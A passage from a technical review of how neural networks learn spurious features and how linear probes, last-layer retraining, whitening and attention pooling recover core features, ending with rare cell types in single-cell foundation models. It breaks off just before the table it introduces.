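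The training loss is lowest when the network puts weight α on the core signal and 1 − α on the spurious one, with

α = η_spu² / (η_core² + η_spu²).

Training weights the core and spurious signals by the usual rule for averaging two noisy measurements, in which the noisier one counts for less. Refitting the head can undo this mixture only if the representation keeps the two signals separable. Suppose the representation is a single number, α times the core signal plus 1 − α times the spurious one, and the core signal has variance 1. With noise levels η_core = 0.1 and η_spu = 0.5, α is 0.96. The number is then almost pure core signal at test time, and a refitted head, which can only rescale it, explains more than 99.9% of the core signal's variance. If the noise levels are swapped, α drops to 0.04 and the best rescaling explains about 14%.

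Wider representations can keep the signals apart to some degree, and the theorems cover them. When η_core is smaller than η_spu, the test error after refitting is at most (1 + η_core²/η_spu²) times the lowest possible error, plus a term that shrinks as training goes on. The limit is therefore less than twice the optimum. When η_core is larger, the error in the limit of long training is at least

1 + (η_core² / 2η_spu²) × k

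times the optimum, where k is at most 1 and depends on the final weights. If k is small, this bound says little. Longer training does not help here, since the mixture is what minimizes the training loss.

Ye and colleagues tested the prediction on Waterbirds by flipping a growing share of the labels. They chose the flips so that the background still agreed with 95% of the labels (5% spurious noise). The labels were noisy in training and refitting, and clean at test. The table compares a probe on an ERM-trained ResNet-50 with a probe on frozen ImageNet features, in percent.

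| Flipped labels | ERM features, probed | Frozen ImageNet features, probed |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 95.0 | 93.2 |
| 2% | 93.6 | 92.9 |
| 4% | 92.8 | 92.6 |
| 6% | 90.8 | 93.0 |
| 8% | 88.5 | 92.7 |
| 10% | 87.6 | 93.1 |

(These are accuracies on the worse of two groups, defined by background alone, because flipped labels make the usual four groups meaningless. They are not comparable with the four-group figures for Waterbirds.)

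Both probes were fitted to equally noisy labels, and the right-hand column hardly changes, so nearly all of the decline in the left-hand column must come from how training changed the features. The columns cross between 4% and 6% core noise, close to where it exceeds the background's 5%, as the theory predicts.

This agreement is weak evidence by itself, because flipped labels also push a large network to memorize wrong answers, which could spoil its features even if the background played no part. The Dominoes experiment is more informative because Ye and colleagues varied the noise in the vehicle and digit labels independently, from 0% to 20% each. ERM changed probed accuracy by between +6.7 and −12 points relative to the ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-18 they started from. With vehicle noise held fixed, the change became less favourable as the digits became more reliable, which memorizing wrong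 vehicle labels would not by itself explain.

The crossing point doesn't hold exactly on every dataset. On a version of CelebA with 6% spurious noise, the gain from ERM fell from 2.5 points to 0.5 as the core noise rose to 10%, but it never became a loss. Training with a quarter of the representation frozen at its pretrained values gave 92.4% on Waterbirds at 10% noise, which supports the explanation that ERM had overwritten useful features.

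### Noise in the features

Yang, Dziugaite and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias*, place the noise in the inputs and keep the labels clean. Each input is the sum of a core vector v_c, a spurious vector v_s and random noise, and a two-layer network learns the labels +1 and −1 with a squared loss. Early in training, the contribution of each feature to the output grows in proportion to the number of steps and to

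- core: ‖v_c‖² × n_c / n
- spurious: ‖v_s‖² × (n_c,s − n_c′,s) / n,

where n_c is the number of examples in class c, n_c,s the number of those with the spurious feature s, and n_c′,s the number with s in the other class. With two equal classes and 95% agreement, the factors are 0.5 for the core feature and 0.475 − 0.025 = 0.45 for the spurious one. If the two vectors are equally long, the core feature is thus slightly ahead, even at the correlation found in Waterbirds. The spurious feature takes the lead when its vector is longer, meaning that it is a stronger signal in the input.

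Later in training, noise matters more. Let R_s and R_c be the noise in the spurious and core features, each divided by the length of that feature's vector. If the minority groups are a vanishing share of the data, the core feature contributes at most about √2 R_s/R_c to the output on majority examples. When R_s is a tenth of R_c, this bound is about 0.14, compared with a target of 1. Yang and colleagues prove this for the network's output early in training, so their result concerns how much the network uses the core feature and leaves open what a probe would find in the hidden layer.

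### How a shortcut slows the core feature

In both of these analyses a linear function of the input can extract the core feature. Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, looked at features that differ in difficulty. Their inputs are lists of +1 and −1. The core feature is a function of one set of entries and always equals the label. The spurious feature is a function of a different set and agrees with the label in a share ρ of the examples. (A spurious feature that is easier to learn than the core feature is often called a shortcut.) In one version, both functions are parities, the product of d entries. In the other they are staircase functions, which give the sign of

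x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ + … + x₁x₂⋯x_d,

so that learning each term helps with the next. Raising d makes either function harder, and much faster for parities.

A two-layer network with 100 hidden units was trained on fresh examples at every step, which rules out memorization. It learned the core feature perfectly even at ρ = 0.99, but it needed more time. The delay was small until ρ reached about 0.8 and then grew steeply. Simpler shortcuts caused longer delays, and even a shortcut nearly as complex as the core feature caused some delay.

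Their theory for parities explains the order of learning. At the start of training, the gradient on the entries of a parity shrinks by a factor of roughly √n for each additional entry in the product, where n is the input length, so the network initially learns simple parities much faster.

A short calculation then gives the size of the delay. Suppose that the network has learned the shortcut and nothing else. The best it can do is to give the label a probability of ρ when the shortcut agrees and 1 − ρ when it does not. An example pushes the weights in proportion to the probability that the network still gives to the wrong answer, which is 1 − ρ for majority examples and ρ for minority ones. Weighting each by its share of the data, the total push towards the core feature is

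ρ(1 − ρ) + (1 − ρ)ρ = 2ρ(1 − ρ).

Without a shortcut, the untrained network gives each answer a probability of 1/2, and the push is 1/2. The ratio is 4ρ(1 − ρ):

| Agreement between shortcut and label | 50% | 80% | 90% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of core learning, relative to no shortcut | 1 | 0.64 | 0.36 | 0.19 | 0.04 |

At 95% agreement, as in Waterbirds, a network that has already learned the shortcut starts learning the core feature at about a fifth of the normal speed. At 99% agreement, the starting speed is one twenty-fifth of normal, and at 100% it is zero.

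When training data is limited, this kind of delay can become permanent. Given 20,000 parity examples, many of Qiu and colleagues' networks learned little of the core feature. They also built two harder datasets and refitted the head of the trained network on group-balanced data. On a staircase task with 60,000 examples and 90% agreement between the shortcut and the core feature, the refitted network reached a mean group accuracy of about 81%, compared with about 88% for a network trained on data with no correlation. On a task with cats and dogs as the core feature, cars and trucks as the shortcut, and 95% agreement, the figures were about 78% and 85%. In both tasks, training with the shortcut left a worse representation than clean training did, and refitting the head did not make up the difference.

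### Separate units for the two features

Kirichenko and colleagues showed that refitting the head works but did not explain how the two features come to be separable. Qiu and colleagues examined each hidden unit's input weights in the networks trained on Boolean data and found that the units had divided into two sets. One set kept large weights on the shortcut's entries throughout training. The other started without this emphasis and slowly developed large weights on the core entries. Refitting the head on balanced parity data cut its mean weight on the shortcut units from 0.97 to 0.01, but on the core units only from 1.53 to 0.57.

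Under idealized assumptions, they also prove that a unit specialized in the shortcut receives no gradient from the core entries once the core units respond uniformly. Such units do not switch to the core feature, so a small network may have too few units left to learn it.

They report the same division in ResNet-50 networks trained on Waterbirds, Dominoes and CelebA, but the evidence there is weaker. They refitted the head once to predict the core feature and once to predict the spurious one, and counted the entries of the representation that received large weights. On Waterbirds, 135 entries received large weights for the bird and 72 for the background, with 6 in common. Two random selections of those sizes from the 2,048 entries would share about 5. On CelebA the counts were 149 and 134, with 12 in common, against about 10 by chance. We would expect overlaps this small if the two sets were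 unrelated, so they do not show that training had assigned separate entries to the two features.

The shortcut can also fade. At about 60% agreement, it became less decodable once the network had learned the core feature, but at high agreement it remained decodable even with weight decay.

### A proof for XOR

The delay calculation assumes that the network has already split into a part that has learned the shortcut and a part that has learned nothing. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) drops this assumption and follows training from start to finish on one task. The input is a list of d entries, each +1 or −1. The label is −x₁x₂, which is +1 when the first two entries differ. The third entry, x₃, equals the label except in a share ε = 1 − ρ of the examples. LaBonte and Muthukumar train both layers of a two-layer network from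 random weights, on fresh batches, with logistic loss.

Without the shortcut, such a network learns XOR from only slightly more than d examples (d times a power of log d). By the theorem, if ε is much smaller than 1/log d and the learning rate, width, initial weights and batch size lie in certain ranges, then after as many steps as would suffice for XOR alone, accuracy tends to 100% on the majority and 0% on the minority as d grows. When the initial weights are very small, the theorem requires larger batches, so the network sees far more examples than it would need for XOR alone and still does not learn it.

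The proof follows the input weights w and the output weight a of each hidden unit. The weight on x₃ very quickly takes the same sign as a. The two then make each other grow, and the weight on x₃ increases exponentially. The part of w that responds to XOR grows at a similar rate, but its initial push is smaller by a factor of about √d. A unit can learn XOR only from inputs where x₁ and x₂ determine whether the unit is on or off, and these are rare while the other d − 3 random entries dominate the sum.

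In the next phase, the shortcut classifies the majority examples correctly with growing confidence, so they push the weights less and less, and the XOR part almost stops growing. The minority examples still push against the shortcut, but only with weight ε. By the end of the period the theorem covers, the majority's push has fallen to about 1/log d, so the theorem needs ε to be much smaller than that.

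The theorem concerns the network's own output, but a step in its proof also implies a limit on linear probes. Once the weight on x₃ exceeds everything else in every unit, x₃ alone decides which units are on for nearly all inputs. With x₃ fixed, the activations are then linear functions of the input, and so is any linear probe fitted to them. A linear rule can classify at most three of the four combinations of x₁ and x₂ correctly, so on balanced data such a probe would average no more than about 75% accuracy. Replacing the original head would therefore not repair the network in this case.

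When ε stays fixed as d grows, the theorem does not apply. In simulations with d = 100 and a large enough minority, the weight on x₃ first grew and then shrank, and around step 500 several units picked up XOR while others kept the shortcut. LaBonte and Muthukumar have only an idealized proof for this case. It treats a single representative unit and ignores the effect of the growing XOR part on the loss. If that part starts at size w₀, it catches up with the shortcut after a time

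log(√γ / w₀) / (2ε(1 − ε)γ), where γ = log((1 − ε)/ε),

measured in steps times the learning rate. For w₀ = 0.01 this comes to about 13 when the minority is 10% of the data, 59 when it is 1% and 404 when it is 0.1%. A rigorous analysis of the full network with a fixed ε remains open.

### Conditions for each outcome

Correlation strength, relative difficulty and training time all affect how soon a network learns the core feature. Label noise instead changes the solution that training approaches, and training longer does not correct this.

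| Condition | Core feature probably decodable | Core feature probably weak or absent |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation | A fixed share of examples contradicts the shortcut | Almost none do, or none at all |
| Noise | The core feature matches the label more reliably than the shortcut | The shortcut matches it more reliably |
| Difficulty | The starting network already exposes the core feature, or the shortcut is no simpler | The core feature needs a nonlinear combination and the shortcut is nearly linear |
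| Training | Long, with plentiful data | Short, or on few examples |

Under the noise rule of Ye and colleagues, networks should have favored Hermann and Lampinen's XOR feature when it was right 90% of the time and the easy feature 80%. They favored the easy feature instead, because the rule assumes unlimited data and two equally simple features, and neither condition held. When the easy feature was right only 65% of the time, the networks still learned it first, but then learned the XOR feature and partly lost the easy one.

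Pretrained starting weights can make the delay irrelevant. Waterbirds has clean labels and some contradicting examples, and ImageNet features already expose the bird. It therefore matters little that ERM would learn the bird slowly at 95% agreement. With random starting weights and the same small training set, the delay matters again, and the network hardly learns the bird in experiments by Qiu and colleagues and by Izmailov and colleagues. On CelebA, the much larger training set makes up for random starting weights.

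The Dominoes probes also fit this account. For cars and trucks, the probe lost no accuracy at 95% correlation and some at 99%, where the calculation predicts a long delay. At 100%, where the predicted speed is zero, the probe did no better than the digit-only baseline.

The noise row is the hardest to check on real data, because the experimenter rarely knows how often the labels are wrong. Qiu and colleagues point out that human annotators find some labels in MultiNLI and CivilComments ambiguous, which would count as core noise. If so, a gain from ERM on those datasets, such as the one Izmailov and colleagues measured on MultiNLI, suggests that the spurious features are even noisier than the core feature.

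## How the probe's data and scaling change the result

The experiments so far mostly varied the network and fitted the same kind of probe each time. Varying the probe on a fixed network can change worst-group accuracy just as much, so a probe's score depends partly on how researchers fitted it.

In *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations*, LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar (2023) split training sets at random, trained a network on 95% of the data and refitted its head on the other 5%. They balanced the classes in both stages but used no group labels, so minority groups were equally rare in both parts. Compared with class-balanced training on all the data, worst-group accuracy rose by as much as 17 points on Waterbirds, CelebA and CivilComments, but fell on MultiNLI. They called the gain a "free lunch" because it needed no extra data or labels, and they left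 its cause to later work.

### A first explanation: neural collapse

Hill and colleagues studied this question and first suspected neural collapse. Late in training, the representations of a class's training examples can shrink towards their common mean. Most examples of a class come from its majority group, so the mean lies close to the majority, and a head that separates such means classifies the minority badly. The representations of held-out examples do not collapse this way, because the network never trained on them. Known theory also predicts that gradient descent on unpenalized logistic regression moves towards the maximum-margin classifier, which leaves the widest gap between the classes. Under some conditions, this classifier also has the best worst-group accuracy. A new head might therefore improve worst-group accuracy even when it is trained on imbalanced data.

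To test for collapse, they compared the spread of the activations within classes with the spread between class means:

NC₁ = (1/C) tr(Σ_W Σ_B⁺).

Here C is the number of classes, Σ_W is the covariance of the activations around their class means, Σ_B is the covariance of the class means, ⁺ is the pseudo-inverse, and tr is the trace, the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. NC₁ is zero when every example's activations equal their class mean. For ResNet-50, Σ_W and Σ_B have 100,352 rows and columns each and would together fill 150 GiB of memory. Hill and colleagues estimated the trace without building these matrices. They drew vectors z of independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, for which zᵀMz equals the trace of a square matrix M on average. This took about 2.3 MiB.

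On all four datasets, NC₁ fell in the first few epochs and then stayed roughly level, even when training ran for more than three times the usual number of steps. Its training and held-out values were within a factor of ten of each other. Hill and colleagues concluded that collapse probably plays no significant part in these benchmarks. The evidence doesn't fully support that conclusion, since a factor of ten leaves room for a real difference. They also seem to have measured the activations before the network averages over image positions, since 100,352 is 2,048 channels times 49 positions. The 2,048 averages that the head takes as input could collapse while activations at single positions still vary.

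The evidence for the second half of the hypothesis was weaker. After ten times the usual number of steps, the refitted head was still far from the maximum-margin classifier. The smallest margin in a group also predicted that group's test accuracy poorly, with correlations below 0.3 on Waterbirds, around 0.5 on CelebA and close to zero on CivilComments.

### Group balance in the held-out data

Hill and colleagues then varied the group ratio, the size of a class's minority group divided by that of its majority group. They set it separately for the training data and the held-out data, using five values between 0.05 and 1, and kept the classes balanced and the total amount of data constant. They trained the ERM networks on both sets combined, so that both methods used the same data. Refitting clearly beat ERM only when the held-out data had better group balance than the training data.

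With data quantity and group balance matched, the worst-group accuracies of refitted and ERM networks had an average correlation above 0.9 on Waterbirds and CivilComments. Depending on the held-out ratio, the correlation ranged from 0.74 to 0.87 on MultiNLI and from 0.35 to 0.93 on CelebA. Each coefficient was computed from only five group ratios. On MultiNLI, accuracy fell as the groups approached equal size. Hill and colleagues cite earlier work in which the best mixture for that dataset over-represents the majority groups, so a group-balanced probe is not always the best linear probe.

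One explanation of the free lunch from a class-balanced refit of the head is that LaBonte and colleagues balanced the classes by drawing examples of rare classes more often. During ERM, this sampling lowers worst-group accuracy on CelebA and CivilComments as training goes on, but it does no such harm when used to refit the head on a frozen representation. In the experiments behind this explanation, a class-balanced refit recovered the accuracy of the best class-balanced ERM network even when it started from a badly balanced one, so most of the damage must have been in the head. In a few combinations on CelebA and CivilComments, the refit beat every ERM network by more than a standard deviation, and balance may not explain those cases.

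LaBonte and colleagues also measured the effect of balance alone. They trained networks with class-balanced ERM, froze them, and refitted the head on half of the validation set, changing only how often they sampled each example. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent.

| Sampling for the refit | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examples as they come | 88.0 | 41.9 | 57.6 | 64.6 |
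| Classes balanced | 92.6 | 73.7 | 80.4 | 64.7 |
| Groups balanced | 92.4 | 87.0 | 81.8 | 70.8 |

All three CelebA results come from the same features, but from the first row one would conclude that the network had hardly learned to recognize blond hair on men, and from the last that it had learned to do so well. On CivilComments, almost all of the gain comes from balancing the classes, and on MultiNLI, whose classes are already balanced, all of it comes from balancing the groups. The Waterbirds result barely changes because its validation set already shows each kind of bird equally often on land and on water.

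A few minority examples are enough to raise the score. LaBonte and colleagues started with a balanced set (92 people from each group on CelebA) and replaced blond men with blond women, keeping the total fixed. With a quarter of the minority examples left (23 blond men and 161 blond women on CelebA), refitting gave 67% of the full gain over ERM, averaged over the four datasets.

### Examples the network has already seen

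Menon and colleagues refitted heads on part of the training data, and Kirichenko and colleagues later reported that held-out data work significantly better. LaBonte and colleagues compared training data and held-out data directly, with balanced classes throughout.

| Worst-group accuracy (%) | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM, own head | 72.6 | 66.3 | 60.2 | 67.4 |
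| Head refitted on the training data | 71.0 | 66.9 | 61.9 | 67.0 |
| Head refitted on a held-out part of the training data | 77.4 | 73.0 | 77.9 | 63.0 |

Refitting on reused data changed the accuracy by less than two points on every dataset. The group-balanced results for CelebA and CivilComments show that the features allow better heads than the original ones, which someone who ran only the reused-data probe would miss. The last row has an advantage because it reports the best of four ways of splitting the data. The 4.8-point gain on Waterbirds is also not much larger than the standard deviation between ERM runs (3.2), so only the CivilComments gain is clear. Accuracy probably dropped on MultiNLI because the split removed examples that the network needed.

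The ERM network that Sagawa and colleagues trained on CelebA suggests why reused training data are so uninformative. It fitted almost every training image but failed on most new blond men. When a regression is fitted to the same training images, the old head's weights already give almost no loss on blond men. Drawing the blond men more often multiplies a loss that is close to zero, so it does little to change the weights. New blond men are often on the wrong side of the old boundary, so fitting them requires moving it.

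Kirichenko and colleagues got a large gain from refitting a Waterbirds head on training images, but that network had been trained without the mismatched images, so the examples that mattered were new to it. Kang and colleagues could not hold out images this way in their long-tailed experiments, because a class with five images has none to spare. Their refitted heads may therefore understate how much the representation encodes about rare classes.

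The choice of held-out examples also matters. LaBonte and colleagues continued training the old head on small sets chosen in different ways. On CivilComments, worst-group accuracy was 62.7% with examples the network had misclassified and 80.5% with random ones. On MultiNLI the order reversed, with 72.2% for misclassified examples and 65.0% for random ones. Misclassified examples include many from the minority groups but also the noisiest ones, and which dominates seems to depend on the dataset.

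### Why a small-weight classifier prefers high-variance directions

Two researchers can fit a probe to the same examples and still disagree, because a linear fit also depends on the scale of its inputs. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, derive how. For labels y of +1 and −1 and representations x, shifted so that their mean is zero, a penalized logistic regression minimizes

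(1/n) Σᵢ log(1 + exp(−yᵢ w·xᵢ)) + τ‖w‖².

The covariance matrix of the representations has eigenvectors u_k, which are perpendicular directions, and eigenvalues λ_k, which are the variances along them. Whitening rescales every direction to variance 1. In whitened coordinates the inputs and weights become

z_k = (u_k·x) / √λ_k and v_k = √λ_k (u_k·w).

The square roots cancel in the product, so v·z = w·x and every score stays the same. They do not cancel in the penalty:

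‖w‖² = Σ_k (u_k·w)² = Σ_k v_k² / λ_k.

The coefficient v_k is the change in the score when the input moves one standard deviation along u_k. For the same v_k, the penalty is a hundred times smaller along a direction with variance 100 than along one with variance 1. On separable data, the fit still favors high-variance directions as τ shrinks to zero, because it approaches the separating classifier with the smallest Σ v_k²/λ_k, which is the maximum-margin classifier.

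Suppose the background direction has variance 25 and the bird direction has variance 1. One waterbird lies one standard deviation towards water along the background direction and 1.5 standard deviations along the bird direction. The classifier must give it a score of at least 1, so v₁ + 1.5v₂ ≥ 1. At the original scale, the fit minimizes v₁²/25 + v₂², so the coefficients v₁ and v₂ are proportional to 25 × 1 and 1 × 1.5. After whitening, the fit minimizes v₁² + v₂², so they are proportional to 1 and 1.5. The last column shows the result when the same bird appears over land, so that z₁ = −1.

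| Fit | Background coefficient v₁ | Bird coefficient v₂ | Penalty v₁²/25 + v₂² | Score over water | Score over land |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original scale | 0.92 | 0.06 | 0.037 | 1 | −0.83 |
| Whitened | 0.31 | 0.46 | 0.217 | 1 | +0.38 |

Both classifiers fit the training image equally well, but the first misclassifies the bird over land as a landbird and the second classifies it correctly. At the original scale, the second classifier's penalty is about six times the first's, so fitting never selects it.

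Scale stops affecting the result once the training data rule out relying on the background. If the bird over land is also in the training set, the fit must also satisfy −v₁ + 1.5v₂ ≥ 1, and the solution with the smallest coefficients at either scale is v₁ = 0 and v₂ = 0.67. Real probes fall between these cases. With 2,048 entries and only 56 waterbirds on land, a classifier can keep its large coefficient on the background and fit the exceptions using noise that happens to distinguish them.

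### What whitening changed on the benchmarks

Whitening does not change the information in a representation, since the same linear classifiers are available before and after. Holstege and colleagues nevertheless found that it raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by 13.5 points, averaged over ten runs. They fine-tuned a ResNet-50 by ERM, then fitted a class-balanced probe to the same training images without using group labels. Whitening also gave a significant gain on CelebA, but the difference on MultiNLI was not significant with either BERT or the newer DeBERTa-v3.

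In practice, whitening needs a correction because dividing by a variance close to zero greatly amplifies directions that hold only noise. Holstege and colleagues therefore used an estimator that adjusts each variance before the division. In a simulation with 1,000 examples, whitening without this correction did poorly when there were about as many noise features as examples.

Their explanation is that spurious features tend to lie along high-variance directions. They measured this by dividing the variance of a classifier's score by its squared weight norm. If the two directions in the example above are uncorrelated, this ratio is 23 for the first classifier and 1.4 for the second. Whitening lowered the ratio on every dataset, including MultiNLI, where worst-group accuracy did not improve. For MultiNLI, they suggest that negation words may not be a high-variance feature, and that a classifier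 may need them to judge whether one sentence follows from another.

Their comparison with standardization is harder to fit into this account. Standardization, which DFR normally includes, scales each entry of the representation to variance 1 but leaves the correlations between entries in place. On Waterbirds it did 23.6 points worse than whitening and about 10 points worse than no preprocessing, even though it also reduced the reliance on high-variance directions. Something besides that reliance must also affect how a probe treats the background.

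Holstege and colleagues also prove what a whitened probe converges to in a simple model. The core feature is the label plus noise, and the spurious feature is an attribute plus equally strong noise, multiplied by some scale. The attribute agrees with the label 90% of the time, as in their simulation. There are more noise features than examples, and both numbers grow. With a noise level of 0.1, the coefficient of the core feature approaches 0.97 and that of the spurious feature, measured before scaling, approaches 0.02, whatever the scale. This result depends heavily on the two features being equally noisy. If the core feature's noise is raised to 1, the same formula gives 0.27 and 0.58, so the whitened probe would rely mainly on the spurious feature. Ye and colleagues found that noise affects how networks learn features in the same way, and whitening the representation does not remove this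 effect from the probe.

Whitening also improved DFR on Waterbirds, though not significantly on the other two datasets. In this version of Waterbirds, the validation set keeps the 95% correlation and contains only 13 waterbirds on land. Each balanced fit therefore had at most 52 images to determine 2,048 weights, and with so few images the result depends heavily on the penalty.

Holstege and colleagues required each of their fits to converge, so the formula applies directly to their probes. It applies less directly to a network's original head. Hill and colleagues found that a head trained by ordinary gradient descent stays far from the maximum-margin classifier for a very long time. Scale may well have pushed the original heads towards the background too, but these experiments don't establish it.

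### Features that a refitted head cannot pull apart

Better data and scaling cannot help a linear probe if the representation mixes the two features too thoroughly. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, looked for such mixing in a network that classifies photographs of skin lesions as malignant or benign. Coloured patches stuck to the skin appear in 46% of the benign training images and in none of the malignant ones. To create the missing group, they pasted patches into 60 malignant validation images and 479 malignant test images. They then trained a ResNet-50 by ERM and refitted its head with DFR.

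| Group | ERM accuracy (%) | After DFR (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, no patch | 94.3 | 77.7 |
| Benign, patch | 100.0 | 95.8 |
| Malignant, no patch | 64.4 | 85.8 |
| Malignant, pasted patch | 65.0 | 98.6 |

Le and colleagues define the worst group as the one with the lowest accuracy before the refit, which gives a gain of 21 points. By the usual definition, the worst group after the refit is benign lesions without a patch, and the gain is 13 points. The patch also explains little of the original network's failure on malignant lesions, since the network recognized them about equally often with and without a patch. Malignant lesions are only 12% of the training images, and much of DFR's effect here came from correcting for that imbalance.

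The refitted head seems to respond to patches. Accuracy is higher with a patch than without one in both classes. If patches had pushed every image towards "benign", accuracy on malignant lesions would have fallen. In both the refitting and test data, every malignant image with a patch had the patch pasted in, so the head may have learned that a pasted patch means "malignant" and a real one "benign".

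Le and colleagues based their own argument on activation maps, which mark the parts of an image that contribute most to a score or to a single entry of the representation. DFR had set 96% of the head's weights to zero, including the weights on entries that responded only to patches. But some of the remaining entries responded to the lesion when there was no patch and to the patch instead when there was one. In some test images, the refitted head's map still highlighted the patch. These are selected examples, and Le and colleagues acknowledge that the maps may be inaccurate.

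Chew and Wang (2026), in *Deep Attention Reweighting*, trace the mixing to a particular operation. The last convolutional layer of a network such as ResNet produces a map for each channel j, with an activation A_j(p) at every image position p. Average pooling then reduces each map to a single number,

h_j = (1/P) Σ_p A_j(p),

where P is the number of positions. If a channel responds to a digit in the top half of the image and to a vehicle in the bottom half, the two responses are separate in the map, and h_j holds only their average.

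To measure the mixing, Chew and Wang replaced the bottom half of a Dominoes image with that of another image and recorded how much the network's output changed, then did the same with the top half. The core share is the fraction of the total change that came from the bottom half, which defines the label. Inside an ERM network, most channels had a core share near 50%, but single positions within a channel were often close to 0% or 100%. After pooling, the entries were mixed. Chew and Wang then compared several repairs, all fitted to a small balanced dataset.

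| Network | Core share of the output (%) |
|---|---|
| Trained without the spurious correlation | 95.6 |
| ERM | 69.9 |
| ERM, head refitted (DFR) | 81.6 |
| ERM, head refitted with an extra layer | 83.0 |
| ERM, head and last convolutional layer refitted | 85.7 |
| ERM, head refitted with attention pooling | 95.2 |

Attention pooling replaces the plain average with a weighted one, and a small trained module computes the weights from each image's own maps. It can therefore exclude the top half from the average. Refitting the last convolutional layer trains more parameters but achieved less, so extra capacity alone does not explain the result.

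The effect on accuracy was smaller. In networks trained from random weights, attention pooling beat DFR on all six datasets, by 1.2 to 4.0 points of accuracy on the minority groups combined. On Dominoes it raised the core share by almost 14 points but accuracy by only 3.4, from 75.6% to 79.0%, so most of the remaining errors there must have another cause. On coloured handwritten digits, where colour and shape occupy the same pixels, attention pooling did no better than DFR.

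A linear probe can still recover a feature when each entry mixes it with another. If one entry holds (c + d)/2 and another holds (c − d)/2, where c comes from the vehicle and d from the digit, the two entries sum to c. A probe fails when the mixtures are too similar or too noisy to separate with the available examples. Chew and Wang fitted their heads to 1,000 images, and their results do not show whether a linear head could have separated the vehicle from the digit with a larger balanced set.

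### What failed and successful probes leave undecided

The balanced refit on CelebA showed that the network had learned to encode blond hair on men, even though the unbalanced refit's worst-group accuracy was 41.9%, as one would expect if it had not. A low score is evidence that a feature is absent only if it persists when the probe's data are new to the network and balanced across groups, and when the probe's inputs have been rescaled. If the same probe succeeds on a control network trained without the spurious correlation, the probe itself is unlikely to be the cause of the low score. Qiu and colleagues made this comparison for their staircase and animal tasks. Even then, the conclusion covers only what a linear classifier can read from that layer. In Chew and Wang's work, a refitted head still relied partly on the digit, but an attention module recovered vehicle information from the maps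 just below the representation that the head used.

A high score doesn't show how to find the new classifier without the probe's labels, as with the cheating classifier of Rosenfeld and colleagues. The new head may also still respond to the spurious feature. On Dominoes, the refitted head reached 75.6% on the minority groups, against 67.5% for ERM. But the digit still accounted for 18% of the change in its output, compared with about 4% in the network trained without the correlation.

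## Rare cell types and a probe with more examples than the model

Researchers can train a probe on far more examples of a class than the network had. Dong and Zhong (2026) give an extreme example in *Rethinking Class Imbalance for Single-Cell Foundation Models*. They fine-tuned models to identify a cell's type from its gene activity. Two of the types had only three training cells each, and the models misclassified most of the test cells of both. A linear probe on the frozen representations did better, and Dong and Zhong concluded that the models' classifiers had left part of the signal unused. But their probe was trained on about 27 cells of one type and about 66 of the other.

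### Naming cells by their genes

Sequencing the RNA in a single cell gives a count for each gene, which roughly measures how active the gene is. Dong and Zhong compared scGPT, scBERT and Geneformer, three transformers that process genes much as a language model processes words and were pretrained on large collections of these counts. They fine-tuned all the weights of scGPT and Geneformer but only a small part of scBERT, as is usual for that model. They trained each model on three datasets with six losses, three times per combination, for 162 runs in total.

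Each cell type's score is its F1, which combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of cells assigned to the type that belong to it, and recall is the share of the type's cells that the model labels correctly.

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A recall of 0.9 with a precision of 0.3 gives an F1 of only 0.45, so a model cannot score well by freely assigning cells to a rare type. Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of F1 over cell types. The table shows macro-F1 on the multiple sclerosis (MS) data, averaged over the three models.

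| Loss | What it changes | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | Nothing (this is ERM) | 0.656 |
| Weighted cross-entropy | Weights each cell by the inverse of its type's size | 0.721 |
| Class-balanced | Similar, but the weights level off for large types | 0.716 |
| Focal | Gives less weight to cells the model already classifies confidently | 0.662 |
| LDAM | Demands a wider margin for smaller types | 0.693 |
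| Logit-adjusted | Corrects scores for type frequency, like Balanced Softmax | 0.650 |

The largest type in the MS training data has 603 times as many cells as the smallest, so weighted cross-entropy gives one cell of the smallest type the same weight as 603 cells of the largest. With three cells in the smallest type, the class-balanced formula gives a weight ratio of about 550, so the two losses should produce similar scores, and they do.

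### Two disease types learned from healthy brains

The MS data come from Schirmer, Velmeshev and colleagues (2019), in *Neuronal vulnerability and multilineage diversity in multiple sclerosis*, who sequenced cell nuclei from frozen brain tissue of people with and without the disease. They grouped the nuclei by clustering and named the clusters by known marker genes. According to *Towards a knowledge-enhanced single-cell foundation model* (2026), the version released with scGPT has 7,844 cells from nine healthy controls and 13,468 from 12 people with MS. (Schirmer and colleagues report 12 tissue samples from ten patients.)

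Dong and Zhong trained on the nine controls and tested on the 12 MS donors. They describe this as a test on unseen individuals, but it also tests on diseased tissue after training on healthy tissue. *GenoHoption* (2024) uses the same split and describes it as mimicking a dataset shift.

This matters a great deal for the two difficult types because both are associated with the disease. The phagocytes are immune cells of the brain that have swallowed myelin, the insulation around nerve fibres, along with RNA from the oligodendrocytes that make it. Schirmer and colleagues confirmed this by feeding rat myelin to cultured human and mouse microglia, the brain's resident immune cells, and finding myelin RNA inside them a day later. They describe the other type, oligodendrocyte C, as a cluster specific to MS. The released data leave out types that occur only in the MS samples, but these two remain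 because each includes a few control cells. The models therefore had to learn each type from three cells, all from people without the disease. The test set has 82 phagocytes and 34 oligodendrocyte C cells.

scGPT classified 9 of these 116 cells correctly under cross-entropy and 7 under LDAM. It reached an F1 of 0.329 on oligodendrocyte C with its best loss, so Dong and Zhong overstate the result when they write that both types score near zero whatever the model or loss. Two simpler methods, a nearest-neighbour classifier and a random forest fitted directly to gene activity, did score 0 on both types.

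### What the probe recovered

For each of the two types, Dong and Zhong fitted a class-balanced logistic regression to the representations of the networks trained with cross-entropy. As a control, they did the same for microglial cells, a rare type that the models recover under some losses and miss under others. The table compares the probe's F1 with the best F1 that the same kind of model reached with its own head under any of the six losses.

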